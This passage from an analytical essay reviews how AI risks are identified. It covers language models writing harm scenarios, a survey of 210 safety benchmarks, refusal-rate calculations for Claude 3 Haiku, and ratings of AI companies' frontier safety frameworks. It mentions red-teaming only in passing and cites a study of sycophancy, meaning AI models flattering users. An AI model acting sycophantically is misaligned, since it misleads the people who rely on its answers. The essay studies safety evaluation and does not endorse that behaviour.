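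Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. Their argument is convincing for preparing defences, since a team can plan for a scenario without knowing its probability. It is less convincing for estimating total risk, because bad probabilities can make the estimate worse. The estimate also omits catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and analysts who have worked through many scenarios may forget how much is missing.

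### Language models as scenario writers

Language models can write hundreds of scenarios cheaply, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest using the models alongside people. But the models learn from existing text, so their scenarios might mostly repeat harms people have already described.

For *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos asked OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 to write ten scenarios about generative AI and the media for each of ten broad themes. Of the ten scenarios about well-being, nine mentioned mental harm, two addiction, two damage to someone's reputation, and none physical harm. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which the scenarios covered every specific harm on the researchers' existing list.

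They got a wider range by giving GPT-4 that list of 50 specific harms, but they checked the model's scenarios by hand and discarded those for 11 of the harms. The volunteers who rated the rest found most of them plausible, though a plausible scenario can still be very unlikely. Most of the variety in this study came from people, because Kieslich, Diakopoulos and another colleague had drawn the 50 harms from scenarios written by people.

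GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more recent study found similar limits. Fröhling and colleagues gave six AI agents different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic, and had each work through three rounds of consequences for an AI product. They repeated this 30 times for each product. The number of distinct risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs, and the mix of political, economic, social and other effects was nearly the same each time. Environmental effects were almost absent from the output of all three models they compared, including GPT-5.

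The list of risks could still be incomplete if it stopped growing after 20 runs. The Good–Turing estimate would fall towards zero, but it would measure how likely that model was to produce new types of risk with those instructions, not how many harms the list had missed. The instructions have a large effect. Before the agents had different attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the final round were risks. The share of alarming scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a product is.

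These studies show that language models can be repetitive, but not that they only copy past harms. A model can combine familiar facts into a scenario that no one has written down. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model describes a harm that became known only after its training text ended. But an agency that used the same model to write and judge scenarios would lose the independence that dark speculation depends on.

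### How far current practice looks for unknown risks

Most safety tests check for problems that researchers already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people understood the risks each one covered.

| Category | What the benchmarks test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Confirmed problems, mostly with fixed prompts | 170 |
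| Known unknowns | Expected problems that researchers do not fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but usually missing from safety tests | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

The last number is low partly because a behaviour is no longer unforeseen once someone has written a test for it. One of the two is Ethan Perez and colleagues' work on sycophancy, which used language models to write the tests. Open-ended searches can therefore find unexpected problems, and language models can help with the search. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a clear statement of the risks they did not cover.

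The benchmarks also provide little of the information needed to estimate risk. The main or only measure in 166 of them is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity scale.

How often a model fails in use depends on what people ask it, which a benchmark failure rate does not measure. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But requests for sexual content made up 5.93% of real conversations, compared with 0.05% for self-harm. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are, as Yu and colleagues recommend, makes failures on sexual content about 820 times as frequent as failures on self-harm. (Their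 published table implies a smaller gap, but its result for sexual content does not follow from its own inputs.) These frequencies still leave out severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than one about sexual content.

Companies' written policies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the documents in which 12 AI developers set out their if-then commitments and other safety measures. Its 65 criteria were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

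All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on processes for identifying new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions possible tests for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process designed to find new risks. Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios for some harms they already track, but no company publishes probability or severity scores for its scenarios.

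These ratings cover written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks. They also rated a version of Anthropic's policy that predates the one it adopted in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

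They calculate that a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But its peers have almost no methods it could copy for finding new kinds of risk.
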